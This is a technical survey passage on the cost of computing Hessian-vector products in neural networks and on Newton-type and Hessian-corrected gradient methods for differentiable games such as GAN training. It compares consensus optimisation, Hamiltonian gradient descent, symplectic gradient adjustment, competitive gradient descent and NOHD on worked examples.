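Every step in the previous section requires solving a linear system in J or JᵀJ. When the players are neural networks, these matrices are too large to store. For a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that the Hessian would take up 1.9 petabytes and require months to assemble on a GPU. Multiplying the same Hessian by one vector takes about a second. Iterative solvers need only these products, so the time for a Newton step is roughly the time for one product multiplied by the number of products.

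### Forward and reverse differentiation

Automatic differentiation breaks a program into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. Forward mode computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change as the input moves in a chosen direction v. At the output, this rate of change is the program's Jacobian times v. Forward mode does not need to store intermediate values for a later pass, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the computation.

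Reverse mode runs the program once and keeps its intermediate values. A second pass works backwards from the output to find how strongly the output depends on each value. This computes the transposed Jacobian times a vector. For a function with a single output, one reverse pass gives the whole gradient, while forward mode would need one pass per variable. However, reverse mode needs memory that grows with the length of the computation. *The Autodiff Cookbook*, in the documentation of the Python differentiation library JAX, says that either mode takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function alone.

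### Pearlmutter's method

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the variables move in the direction v. The obvious approximation is a finite difference, [∇f(z + rv) − ∇f(z)]/r for small r. It is inaccurate when r is too large, because higher derivatives distort the result, and when r is too small, because subtracting two nearly equal vectors loses most of the significant digits.

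Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, avoided this dilemma by taking the limit before computing anything. Define the operator

R{g(z)} = d/dr g(z + rv) at r = 0.

Then Hv = R{∇f}. The operator obeys the ordinary differentiation rules for sums, products and compositions, and R{z} = v, so applying it to each line of a program that computes a gradient gives a program that computes Hv exactly. For example, if a unit in a network computes xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢyⱼ, the new line is R{xᵢ} = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢR{yⱼ} + vⱼᵢyⱼ).

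For the cubic game of the previous section, f = x³/3 + x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, the gradient is (x² + x + 10y, 10x − y). Applying the operator to this gradient with v = (a, b) gives Hv = ((2x + 1)a + 10b, 10a − b) without forming the matrix H. Pearlmutter estimated that this takes about as much work as computing one gradient, with memory proportional to the number of variables, and noted that Werbos and Møller had independently found the same algorithm for layered networks.

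### Three orders of differentiation

Software can combine forward and reverse modes in three ways. Forward-over-reverse, which is Pearlmutter's method, differentiates the gradient program in the direction v. Reverse-over-forward computes the slope of f along v and then takes the gradient of that slope. Reverse-over-reverse computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result in reverse mode.

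Matrix multiplications take most of the time in large networks, so it is natural to measure computation by counting them. A linear layer Y = XW takes one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a gradient takes three. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, count nine for reverse-over-reverse, as many as three gradients. Forward-over-reverse and reverse-over-forward also take nine. In forward-over-reverse, both factors in each of the gradient's three multiplications change with v, so the product rule adds two multiplications for each. In reverse-over-forward, the forward pass has three multiplications, and each requires two more in the backward pass.

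| Order | Multiplications per layer (gradient: 3) | Intermediate values kept for a reverse pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-over-reverse | 9 | Those of f |
| Reverse-over-forward | 9 | Those of f and of its slope along v |
| Reverse-over-reverse | 9 | Those of f and of its gradient |

Three of the nine multiplications compute the gradient. A program that saves their results can compute each further Hessian-vector product at the same point with six multiplications, as many as two gradients take. This helps a solver that needs many products at one point.

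Other estimates are close to this. *Rod Flow* (2026) estimates that forward-over-reverse takes roughly as much computation as two gradients. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that a product takes about 12 evaluations of f, which is four gradients if a gradient takes three evaluations. In theory, forward-over-reverse uses less memory than the other two orders, and JAX's documentation recommends it for speed too. In its small example with 1,200 variables, forward-over-reverse took 3.1 milliseconds and the other two orders took 10 to 12, though times varied widely between runs.

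### Measured times

*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison. It times all three orders on an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer (ViT) and a language transformer (BERT), using an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. In compiled JAX, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient on all three networks, and reverse-over-reverse was slightly slower than the other orders. In PyTorch, the ratio was similar for ResNet34 but rose to between four and five for the transformers, where forward-over-reverse was unexpectedly slower than reverse-over-reverse. Dagréou and colleagues suspected that the cause was the immaturity of PyTorch's newer differentiation module, which they could not compile. Across the benchmark, an HVP needed two to three times the memory of a gradient. In JAX without compilation, reverse-over-reverse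 used the most memory, as theory predicts, but compilation removed the differences between the orders.

Later PyTorch measurements are no better. *Position* (2025), which presents the curvature library curvlinops, reports that a Hessian-vector product takes 4.5 to 5.5 times as long as a gradient and uses 3 to 4.5 times as much memory, on an image network with 26 million parameters and a language model with 124 million. Products with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix used fewer resources. A more recent run in curvlinops' *Benchmarking linear operators*, with PyTorch 2.11, gives lower ratios, but for a small network on a CPU.

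| Measurement | Setting | Time, in gradients | Memory, in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagréou and colleagues | JAX, compiled, three networks, A100 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Dagréou and colleagues | PyTorch, ViT and BERT, A100 | 4–5 | 3–3.5 |
| *Position* | PyTorch, ResNet50 and nanoGPT, A40 | 4.5–5.5 | 3–4.5 |
| curvlinops | PyTorch 2.11, small network, CPU | 3.1 (2.5 compiled) | 1.1 |

The preferred order also depends on the software. *Sound Matching an Analogue Levelling Amplifier Using the Newton-Raphson Method* (2025) computed full Hessians in PyTorch and found that, within the newer module, forward-over-reverse took as long as reverse-over-reverse and used 50% more memory. The number of backward passes does not reliably predict running time either. In *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026), an optimiser with one HVP per step makes two differentiation passes, but its epochs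 took 2.7 times as long as a first-order method's. The first pass has to build and keep a record of the gradient computation, and the second has to traverse it.

### Attention and models split across devices

Large transformers raise two further difficulties. First, PyTorch's fast attention routines do not support a second differentiation, so a program that needs HVPs must use the slow routine, which, unlike the fast ones, stores a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. Second, the extra memory strains distributed training. *Nexus* (April 2026) still called exact products prohibitive in practical language-model pretraining for these reasons.

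*FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) supplied the missing routine. On Llama 3.2 1B with 4,096 tokens, the routine cut the time of a second-order step from 653 to 247 milliseconds and the memory from 152 to 40 GiB. It also cut the time to train GPT-2 Small from 3.3 to 1.5 hours with Sophia-H, an optimiser that uses HVPs on every tenth step. Much of that gain came from the steps without HVPs, which the old attention routine had also slowed.

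The other difficulty arises when a model is too large for one device. PyTorch's standard method of splitting parameters across devices loses the record of operations needed for a second backward pass. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) therefore returns to finite differences, which need only two ordinary gradients, at z + εv and z − εv, to estimate the Hessian spectrum of a language model with 120 billion parameters. The loss of precision that Pearlmutter described remains. With the best choice of ε, Granziol and Juarev expect errors of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. An error of 1% may be acceptable for a rough Newton step but is too large for an accurate one.

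### Products with J and Jᵀ

In a zero-sum game, let H be the Hessian of f in all variables together. J is H with the signs of y's rows reversed. We get Jv by computing Hv and reversing the signs of y's entries in the result. We get Jᵀv by reversing the signs of y's entries in v and then multiplying by H. Each requires one HVP. The two sign changes cancel in JᵀJ, so JᵀJ = H², and a Gauss-Newton product requires two HVPs.

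The Newton equation simplifies in the same way. Reversing the sign of y's rows on both sides of Jd = −ω gives

Hd = −∇f,

a system with a symmetric matrix. At a strict local Nash equilibrium H is indefinite, since f curves upward in x and downward in y. In Example 1, H has rows (1, 10) and (10, −1) and eigenvalues ±√101. Adding λI to J keeps this symmetry: it corresponds to adding λ to the diagonal of x's block of H and subtracting λ from the diagonal of y's.

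With n players and different cost functions, player i's part of Jv is the change in ∇ᵢfᵢ as all players move along v. Computing it takes one HVP of fᵢ, so the whole product takes n. The game gradient ω also takes n gradients, one per cost function, so Jv still takes two to five times as much computation as ω. A Gauss-Newton product takes 2n HVPs. Both counts fall when the cost functions share intermediate results, for example when two networks evaluate the same images.

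Because J is not symmetric, the choice between forward and reverse mode affects the result as well as the speed. Forward mode applied to the program for ω returns Jv, and reverse mode returns Jᵀv. In Example 2 with v = (1, 0), Jv is (−1, −3) but Jᵀv is (−1, 3). Code written for an ordinary Hessian, where the two products agree, can therefore compute the wrong step in a game without raising an error. Reverse mode alone can still compute Jv if, for each player i, it differentiates the inner product of ∇fᵢ and v with respect to that player's own variables.

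### Choosing a solver

The right solver depends on whether the matrix is symmetric and whether it is positive definite. All the solvers below build the solution from repeated products with the matrix.

| System | Matrix | Solver | Products per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's own Newton step, near a strict equilibrium | Symmetric, positive definite | Conjugate gradients | 1 with the own-player Hessian |
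| Hd = −∇f (zero-sum) | Symmetric, indefinite | MINRES | 1 with H |
| Jd = −ω (general) | Not symmetric | GMRES | 1 with J |
| (JᵀJ + λI)d = −Jᵀω | Symmetric, positive definite | Conjugate gradients | 1 with J and 1 with Jᵀ |
| Minimise ‖Jd + ω‖² + λ‖d‖² | J itself, any shape | LSQR or LSMR | 1 with J and 1 with Jᵀ |

Conjugate gradients can break down on an indefinite matrix, because each iteration divides by the curvature along the search direction, which may be zero. MINRES avoids this by minimising the norm of the residual, and it stores only a few vectors. GMRES also minimises this norm and works for matrices that are not symmetric, but at every iteration it stores another vector with one entry per parameter. Users often restart it to save memory, which slows convergence.

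In Example 1, circling makes even a good solver look slow at first. Jω is almost perpendicular to ω, so the first iteration of GMRES reduces the residual by only 0.5%, the same as the best GDA step. The second iteration solves the system exactly.

MINRES is never much worse than conjugate gradients on JᵀJ, and is often better. If the eigenvalues of H lie symmetrically around zero, as in Example 1, both need the same number of products. In Example 2, the eigenvalues are 1.16 and −5.16, and MINRES needs two products where conjugate gradients on JᵀJ need four. In the symmetric case with many different eigenvalues, each further digit of accuracy takes about 2.3κ products, where κ is the condition number of J, or about 23 products for κ = 10 and 2,300 for κ = 1,000. A good preconditioner lowers κ and takes little compute to apply.

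### How accurately to solve

A solver that stops early leaves a residual Jd + ω. Dembo, Eisenstat and Steihaug (1982), in *Inexact Newton Methods*, showed how large this residual may be. Their condition at step k is

‖Jd + ω‖ ≤ τₖ‖ω‖.

Near a solution where J is invertible and Lipschitz, the tolerance τₖ determines the rate:

- If τₖ stays below a fixed number less than 1, convergence is linear.
- If τₖ tends to zero, convergence is superlinear.
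- If τₖ is at most a constant times ‖ω‖, convergence is quadratic.

These rates follow from the bound on the linearisation error used in the Newton proof. After the step, the game gradient has length at most τₖ‖ω‖ + (L/2)‖d‖², and near the solution ‖d‖ is at most a constant times ‖ω‖.

A tighter tolerance reduces the number of Newton steps but not necessarily the total number of products. Suppose that each digit of accuracy in the linear system takes m products, and that ‖ω‖ has to fall from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁶. With τ = 0.1, this takes 15 steps of m products each. With τₖ = ‖ω‖, it takes four steps, which need m, 2m, 4m and 8m products. Both total 15m, so the quadratically convergent method uses as many products as the linear one. It saves evaluations of ω, but it saves products only if the solver speeds up as it runs, which solvers of this kind often do when a few eigenvalues lie far from the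 rest.

### Finding negative curvature

We can use the same products to test whether a critical point is an equilibrium, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue of each own-player Hessian. To multiply player i's own-player Hessian by a vector, we pad the vector with zeros for the other players' variables, compute one HVP of fᵢ, and keep only player i's entries.

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and rescales it, until the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue dominates. To find the smallest eigenvalue, we first subtract c times the identity from the matrix, where c is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently. After k products, it produces a k × k matrix with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal, whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the original matrix.

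Lanczos needs far fewer products than power iteration when the negative eigenvalue is small in magnitude. Suppose the eigenvalues run from 1 to 100, except for one at −1. After 100 is subtracted from every eigenvalue, power iteration shrinks the unwanted part of the vector by a factor of only 99/101 per product, so each digit of accuracy takes about 115 products, compared with about 8 for Lanczos. Lanczos adds little work beyond the HVPs; Granziol and Juarev measured an overhead of 1.3% to 1.8%.

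With exact Hessian-vector products, it is easier to reject a candidate equilibrium than to confirm it. A single vector v with vᵀHᵢv < 0, where Hᵢ is player i's own Hessian, proves that the player can lower its loss. A positive Lanczos estimate of the smallest eigenvalue doesn't prove that the candidate is an equilibrium, because the estimate is never below the true value and may be well above it. A solver that stops after ten products can therefore miss negative curvature and accept a point that is not an equilibrium.

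Small negative eigenvalues are common in practice. In language-model pretraining, Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in runs of every size up to 787 million parameters, usually less than a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature. They measured it during training with a single loss function, not at critical points of games, but their results suggest that a test for equilibrium has to resolve eigenvalues much smaller than the largest.

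### Why minibatches raise the bill

With large datasets, each product normally uses a random batch of examples. The solvers above assume a fixed matrix, so they must use the same batch for the whole solve. They therefore compute the step for that batch's matrix, which differs from the matrix for the full dataset. If σ is the smallest singular value of J, an error of size ε in ω can shift the Newton step by ε/σ, so directions with little curvature amplify the noise most. Halving the noise takes four times as many examples, and therefore four times as much computation per product.

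Using a fresh batch for each product avoids relying on a single sample, but eigenvalue estimates then converge much more slowly. Cai and colleagues prove an error bound for such a method that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of products, so guaranteeing one more digit of accuracy takes about 100 times as many products.

How serious this is depends on which eigenvalues are being estimated. For a language model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data and saw no meaningful change in the overall spectrum, which is encouraging for estimates of the large eigenvalues. It is harder to determine whether an eigenvalue close to zero is positive or negative, since an error smaller than the width of a plotted spectrum can reverse its sign.

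### A budget for one Newton step

If each product takes as much compute as three game gradients, a Newton step with 20 iterations of MINRES or GMRES takes as much as 20 × 3 + 1 = 61 gradients. At the five gradients per product measured for transformers in PyTorch, the step takes 101. Conjugate gradients on JᵀJ needs two products per iteration, so a step with 20 iterations takes 121 even at three gradients per product.

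How much the step reduces the game gradient depends on κ. One example is the class of quadratic zero-sum games with many variables in which each pair (x, y) resembles Example 1 but the coupling strength varies between pairs. If κ is 10 and the eigenvalues are spread out, 20 iterations of MINRES reduce the game gradient to about 27% of its original length. The table shows how many gradient steps with the best step sizes give the same reduction.

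| Own-player curvature | Coupling | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA | Newton step, in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | about 270 steps | 7 steps | 61 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 10 | about 2.7 million steps | about 670 steps | 61 |

An alternating step takes one to two units, since the second player needs a gradient at a new point. The step size of 1/20 used for Example 1 in the first section was also smaller than necessary. With 0.18, alternating updates need about 12 steps per digit of accuracy on that example, instead of 45.

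In the first game, the Newton step takes less computation than simultaneous GDA but clearly more than alternating GDA. In a quadratic game, Jv equals ω(z + v) − ω(z), so products with J contain no information that gradients lack, and a solver can save computation only by using that information better. The Newton step does this in the second game, where it takes less than a tenth as much computation as the gradient steps it replaces. Alternating GDA relies on the players' own curvature to pull the iterates inward, and in this game that curvature is very weak, while the strong coupling keeps J well conditioned.

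Example 1 is even more favourable because all its singular values are equal. Two products solve the system, and the whole step takes seven units of computation. Newton steps are therefore most worthwhile when the gradient method is slowed by circling rather than by a wide spread of singular values.

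## 2017 to 2021: Hessian corrections that stop the players from circling

A Newton step in a large game can take as much computation as 60 to 120 gradients. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers looked for corrections that would stop the circling with less computation. Most of these corrections add only one or two Hessian-vector products to a gradient step. The researchers' main motivation was training generative adversarial networks (GANs).

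In a GAN, the generator network turns random noise into artificial data, and the discriminator network learns to distinguish these from real data. The generator learns to produce data that the discriminator classifies as real. Ideally, the artificial data end up following the same distribution as the real data.

At the time, people usually trained GANs with simultaneous or alternating gradient steps, which often oscillated instead of converging. Mescheder and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian J near the equilibrium of a small GAN and found that most lay very close to the imaginary axis. The coupling between the players was therefore much stronger than their own curvature, as in Example 1.

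### Consensus optimisation

Mescheder and colleagues first considered gradient descent on the merit function m = ½‖ω‖², whose gradient is Jᵀω. This worked poorly in practice, so they combined it with the ordinary gradient step:

z ← z − η(ω + γJᵀω), with γ > 0.

This is the same as adding γm to every player's cost. Both players then have an incentive to make the gradients vanish, so Mescheder and colleagues called the method consensus optimisation. In a two-player zero-sum game, computing the extra term in the update takes one Hessian-vector product.

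Close to a critical point, each step multiplies the error by I − η(J + γJᵀJ). Let v be an eigenvector of J + γJᵀJ of length 1, with eigenvalue μ. Splitting J into its symmetric part S and antisymmetric part A gives

Re(μ) = v\*Sv + γ‖Jv‖², and |Im(μ)| = |v\*Av|.

At a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, v\*Sv is never negative, so if J is invertible with smallest singular value σ, the real part of each eigenvalue is at least γσ². This bound is positive even for f = xy, where GDA never converges. Mescheder and colleagues proved that consensus optimisation therefore converges linearly for small enough η.

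The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the imaginary part of the eigenvalues to the real part. For a pair of eigenvalues a ± bi, each step at the best step size multiplies the error by |b|/√(a² + b²). Raising γ increases a and leaves the bound on b unchanged.

In Example 1, JᵀJ = 101 I, so γ = 0.1 changes the eigenvalues from 1 ± 10i to 11.1 ± 10i. With the best step size, about 0.05, each step multiplies the error by 0.67, compared with 0.995 for GDA. Each further digit of accuracy therefore takes 5.7 steps instead of 463. If an HVP takes as much computation as three gradients, a step takes as much as four, and a digit takes about 23 gradients, roughly the same as well-tuned alternating GDA. With γ = 1, the factor falls to 0.098, and a digit takes one step, or about four gradients.

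In their first experiment, Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN to reproduce eight narrow Gaussian distributions arranged in a circle. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. Over 20,000 steps, simultaneous gradient steps kept jumping between the eight clusters, while consensus optimisation with γ = 10 converged smoothly to the target. The method also trained image GANs without batch normalisation, a stabilising technique that such networks usually needed, but it became less stable in deeper networks. Minibatch gradients are noisy, and squaring them adds the noise variance to m. This biases the correction by an amount inversely proportional to the batch size.

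### A large γ makes every critical point attracting

In Example 2, consensus optimisation speeds up convergence to the false equilibrium. The matrix J + γJᵀJ has trace 2 + 28γ and determinant 6 + 12γ + 36γ², which are both positive for every γ ≥ 0, so the origin is always attracting. With γ = 0.1 and the best step size for each method, consensus optimisation halves the error at each step, while GDA reduces it by only 9%.

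The method can also converge to critical points that repel GDA. In fact, a large enough γ makes any critical point with an invertible J attracting:

1. At a critical point ω = 0, so the terms of the derivative that contain third derivatives of the costs vanish. The derivative of ω + γJᵀω is J + γJᵀJ.
2. By the formula above, each of its eigenvalues has real part v\*Sv + γ‖Jv‖², which is at least s + γσ², where s is the smallest eigenvalue of S.
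3. Since J is invertible, σ > 0. If γ > −s/σ², every real part is positive, and small enough steps converge to the point.

If a game has finitely many critical points, all with invertible J, a single γ works for all of them. As with Newton's method, the signs of the own-player Hessians have no effect.

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, tested f = −x² + y², where x minimises and y maximises. At the origin, each player's choice maximises its own cost. Since J = −2I, the threshold is γ = 1/2. GDA moved away from the origin, but consensus optimisation with γ = 1 converged to it.

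The threshold can be very low. The cubic game used earlier to test Newton's method has a false equilibrium at (−101, −1010), which repels GDA but attracts consensus optimisation once γ exceeds 0.005. Because the curvature there is so strong, it attracts only when the steps are very short, below about 0.0005 for γ = 0.1. That is a hundredth of the best step size at the true equilibrium.

Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged that a high γ can stabilise unstable points and lead to poor solutions. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) adds that the method can introduce spurious points of attraction. For example, a single player with cost x³/3 can always lower its cost by moving left, but the consensus direction, x²(1 + 2γx), is zero at x = −1/(2γ) as well as at x = 0. With γ = 1, the method can stop at x = −1/2, where the slope of the cost is still 1/4.

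### Hamiltonian gradient descent

Hamiltonian gradient descent drops the ordinary gradient and follows the merit function alone:

z ← z − ηJᵀω.

The name comes from Hamiltonian games, whose gradient flow conserves m. A step again takes one HVP in a zero-sum game.

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, proved a rate that holds from any starting point, not only near a solution. Suppose a critical point exists and every singular value of J is at least σ throughout the space. Then

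½‖∇m‖² = ½‖Jᵀω‖² ≥ σ²m,

so the slope of m can vanish only where m itself is zero. Let M be a Lipschitz constant for ∇m. With η = 1/M, standard gradient-descent theory shows that each step multiplies m by at most 1 − σ²/M, so ‖ω‖ shrinks by at least the square root of that factor.

Games in which every own-player Hessian has eigenvalues of at least σ satisfy the assumption with that constant. Games with strong coupling also satisfy it. For a zero-sum objective p(x) + cxᵀy − q(y), where the second derivatives of p and q may be zero but never exceed L in size, c > 2L is enough. Abernethy and colleagues call such games "sufficiently bilinear". Neither p nor q needs to be convex, so the critical point may be a false equilibrium. If we raise the coupling in Example 2 from 3 to 10, the game meets the condition, but the method converges to the same false equilibrium from every start.

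Abernethy and colleagues prove a similar rate for consensus optimisation when γ = 4K/σ², where K is the Lipschitz constant of ω. They treat the ordinary gradient as a disturbance that the consensus term must outweigh. Several of the GAN experiments use γ = 10, which is consistent with this analysis.

They tested the methods on log(1 + eˣ) + cxy − log(1 + eʸ), starting at (5, 5) with step size 0.01. With c = 3, GDA slowly circled inward over 300 steps, while Hamiltonian gradient descent went directly to the solution. With c = 10, GDA diverged and Hamiltonian gradient descent needed about two steps. Part of this speed was luck, because the curvature of m is close to c² = 100, which made 0.01 almost exactly the ideal step size. For the same reason, the method solves Example 1 in one step of size 1/101.

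The method is slower when the singular values of J differ, because the condition number of the curvature matrix JᵀJ is κ², where κ is the condition number of J. On a quadratic game with the best step size, each step multiplies the error by at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). For a single player minimising (x₁² + 100x₂²)/2, this factor is 0.9998, compared with 0.98 for gradient descent. Letcher and colleagues describe multiplication by the Jacobian as the inverse of Newton's method in such cases, because it widens the gap between large and small eigenvalues, while Newton's method closes it.

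The method can still be worthwhile when coupling is strong. In the game from the previous section with own-player curvature 0.01 and couplings from 1 to 10, it needs about 65 steps, or 260 gradients, to reduce the game gradient to 27% of its starting value. Alternating GDA needs about 670 steps, and a Newton step takes 61 gradients.

### Symplectic gradient adjustment

The consensus term has two parts, Jᵀω = Sω + Aᵀω. Only the second counteracts circling. The first worsens the conditioning and can pull a player towards a maximum of its own cost. Balduzzi and colleagues, in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), therefore kept only the antisymmetric part:

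z ← z − η(ω + λAᵀω).

This method is called symplectic gradient adjustment, after the geometry of classical mechanics. In a potential game A = 0, so the method reduces to gradient descent and doesn't converge to maxima, unlike consensus optimisation, which can. Since Aᵀω = (Jᵀω − Jω)/2, each step requires two matrix-vector products, Jω and Jᵀω. Later versions replace these products with low-rank approximations.

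Letcher and colleagues prove local linear convergence to stable fixed points, where J is invertible and S is positive semidefinite. The proof compares the adjusted direction with the gradient of the merit function:

(ω + λAᵀω)ᵀJᵀω = ωᵀSω + λωᵀASω + λ‖Aᵀω‖².

The first and last terms are nonnegative, but the middle one can be negative. The middle term vanishes if S is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise, the sum stays positive if 0 < λ < 4/δ, where δ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. Convergence then follows for small enough η.

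In Example 1, S is the identity, so any positive λ works. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues become 11 ± 9i and the best error factor is 0.63, slightly better than consensus optimisation achieves with γ = 0.1. With λ = 1, the adjusted direction is Jᵀω, and one step reaches the equilibrium.

The adjustment can still stabilise false equilibria. Letcher and colleagues give an example where both players have a small negative curvature −ε and are coupled with strength 1. The origin is a maximum of each player's cost, but the method converges to it whenever λ > ε. They suggest choosing the sign of λ with a test that uses ωᵀJᵀω. This equals ωᵀSω, so it is negative near a point where S is negative definite, and a negative λ then pushes the iterates away.

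This test works in their example but not in Example 2, where S has one negative and one positive eigenvalue. From (1, 0), with λ limited to 1 or −1 and very short steps, the test selects λ = 1 all the way to the false equilibrium.

Letcher and colleagues trained GANs on data from a 75-dimensional Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix had all 75 eigenvalues equal to 1. A GAN trained with RMSProp, a common first-order optimiser, reproduced essentially one of these eigenvalues, while a GAN trained with the adjustment approximately learned all 75, with values between 0.6 and 1.5. On a separate test with 16 Gaussian clusters, consensus optimisation performed about as well as the adjustment.

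### Competitive gradient descent

The corrections above still need short steps when the players are strongly coupled. Schäfer and Anandkumar avoided this by changing the local model behind the gradient step. An ordinary gradient step minimises a linear model of the cost plus a penalty ‖d‖²/(2η) on the step d. In a game, this linear model leaves out the interaction between the players. Competitive gradient descent therefore adds the mixed second derivatives and steps to the Nash equilibrium of the resulting local game.

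In a zero-sum game, setting each player's derivative to zero gives

(I + ηA)d = −ηω.

This resembles a damped Newton step without the own-player Hessians. Schäfer and Anandkumar left these out because including them could move a player with negative curvature towards the worst point of its quadratic model, as Newton's method does.

The inverse of I + ηA has the expansion I − ηA + η²A² − …. Keeping only the first term gives GDA, where each player assumes the other stays still. The second term accounts for the opponent's gradient step, the third for the opponent's anticipation of the player's own step, and so on. Because −A = Aᵀ, the first two terms give symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = η. The series converges only if η times the largest singular value of A is below 1, but solving the linear system works for any η.

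Eliminating y's step leaves a system for x alone:

(I + η²BBᵀ)dₓ = −η(∇ₓf + ηB∇ᵧf), followed by dᵧ = η(∇ᵧf + Bᵀdₓ),

where B contains the mixed derivatives. The matrix is symmetric and positive definite, so conjugate gradients can solve the system. Each iteration needs one product with B and one with Bᵀ, so k iterations take 2k + 2 HVPs per step, including those for the right-hand side and y's step. When the coupling is weak, the matrix is close to the identity and the solver needs few iterations.

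Schäfer and Anandkumar prove local linear convergence in zero-sum games if two matrices, one for each player, are positive definite. The matrix for x is ηP + (I + η²BBᵀ)⁻¹η²BBᵀ, where P is the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, and the matrix for y has the corresponding form. Stronger coupling between the players increases the second term, which improves the guaranteed rate. But the second term can also outweigh a negative P, so the theorem's conditions can hold at points that are not local Nash equilibria.

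On a quadratic zero-sum game, each step of competitive gradient descent multiplies the error by (I + ηA)⁻¹(I − ηS). In Example 1, the factor is |1 − η|/√(1 + 100η²), which is 0.64 at η = 0.1, a step size at which GDA diverges. At η = 1, I + ηA equals J, so the method takes the Newton step and reaches the equilibrium in one step. Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, found the same one-step convergence in a similar game with weaker coupling, and warned that it depends on the example's special structure. In Example 2, competitive gradient descent converges to the false equilibrium for every step size, and its smallest error factor is 0.56.

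The clearest experiment used the game f = αxy, with η = 0.2 for all methods and γ = 1 for consensus optimisation. On this game, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment are the same method.

| Coupling α | Consensus and symplectic adjustment: error factor | Competitive gradient descent: error factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 (oscillates) | 0.86 |
| 6 | 6.3 (diverges) | 0.64 |

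These factors follow from the update formulas and match the behaviour that Schäfer and Anandkumar observed. The comparison mainly tests sensitivity to the step size. At α = 6, consensus optimisation with η = 0.027 would have an error factor of 0.16, much better than 0.64. But the strength of the coupling is usually unknown in a new problem, so finding such a step size takes trial and error.

They also trained a small GAN on two Gaussian clusters with four step sizes from 0.005 to 0.4. Competitive gradient descent gave a reasonable approximation at every step size, while the other methods eventually diverged. When they estimated a covariance matrix, competitive gradient descent was more than twice as fast as the alternatives, even counting the linear solver's computation.

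### NOHD: a choice between two Newton steps

NOHD, short for *Newton Optimization on Helmholtz Decomposition for Continuous Games*, aims for quadratic convergence. Ramponi and Restelli, who published the method in 2021, start from the two classes of games in which one part of J vanishes:

- In a potential game J = S, and the step is −η|S|⁻¹ω. Here |S| is S with negative eigenvalues made positive and very small ones raised to a fixed minimum, which steers the method away from maxima and saddle points of the potential.
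- In a Hamiltonian game J = A, and the step is −A⁻¹ω.

Each is essentially a Newton step for its own class of games. With η = 1, the first converges quadratically near a minimum of the potential where the Hessian is positive definite. The second converges quadratically if A is invertible at the equilibrium.

In other games, NOHD computes both candidates, |S|⁻¹ω and A⁻¹ω, and measures the angle each makes with Jᵀω, the gradient of the merit function m. If the angle for |S|⁻¹ω is at most 90°, the method uses the candidate with the smaller angle, which reduces m more directly. Otherwise, it uses the candidate with the larger angle to move away from what it treats as an unstable point.

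Neither candidate step gives quadratic convergence in general. Near a critical point, the second step multiplies the error by −A⁻¹S, which is zero only if S is zero. In Example 1, NOHD always selects the second step and gains exactly one decimal digit of accuracy per iteration.

Ramponi and Restelli prove that NOHD converges locally to stable fixed points, but their theorem omits a necessary condition on η. The game f = x²/2 + 10xy − 3y²/2 has a strict Nash equilibrium at the origin, yet with η = 1, NOHD can cycle forever between (13, 9) and (2.7, −1.3), taking the second candidate from (13, 9) and the first candidate back. Because the game is quadratic, scaled copies of this cycle exist arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The angle test fails because S is not a multiple of the identity, so |S|⁻¹ω can point in a direction that increases m even near a true equilibrium. In Example 2, NOHD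 also cycles from (1, 0) with η = 1, but with η = 0.1 it converges to the false equilibrium.

The experiments used games much smaller than GANs. Over 50 random starts per game, NOHD needed on average 49% as many steps as the slowest method in matching pennies and 38% as many in rock-paper-scissors. The best competing method in each game needed 84% and 80%, respectively. With 144 parameters, a NOHD update took about as long as a competitive gradient descent update.

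That comparison would not hold for large networks. NOHD forms J in full, which takes one HVP per variable in a zero-sum game, then computes an eigendecomposition of S and solves a linear system with A. In a two-player zero-sum game, A is singular whenever the players have different numbers of variables, as they usually do in GANs. Ramponi and Restelli suggest using a pseudoinverse for bilinear games in which the inverse does not exist.

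### Results on the two examples

The table gives the error factor per step, using the best step size unless stated otherwise. A factor of 0 means one step reaches the critical point.

| Method | Extra work per step in a zero-sum game | Example 1 (true equilibrium) | Example 2 (false equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | None | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| Consensus optimisation, γ = 0.1 | 1 HVP | 0.67 | 0.49 |
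| Hamiltonian gradient descent | 1 HVP | 0 | 0.90 |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment, λ = 0.1 | 2 HVPs | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Competitive gradient descent | 1 linear solve | 0 | 0.56 |
| NOHD | Full J, 1 eigendecomposition, 1 linear solve | 0.1 | Converges with η = 0.1, cycles with η = 1 |

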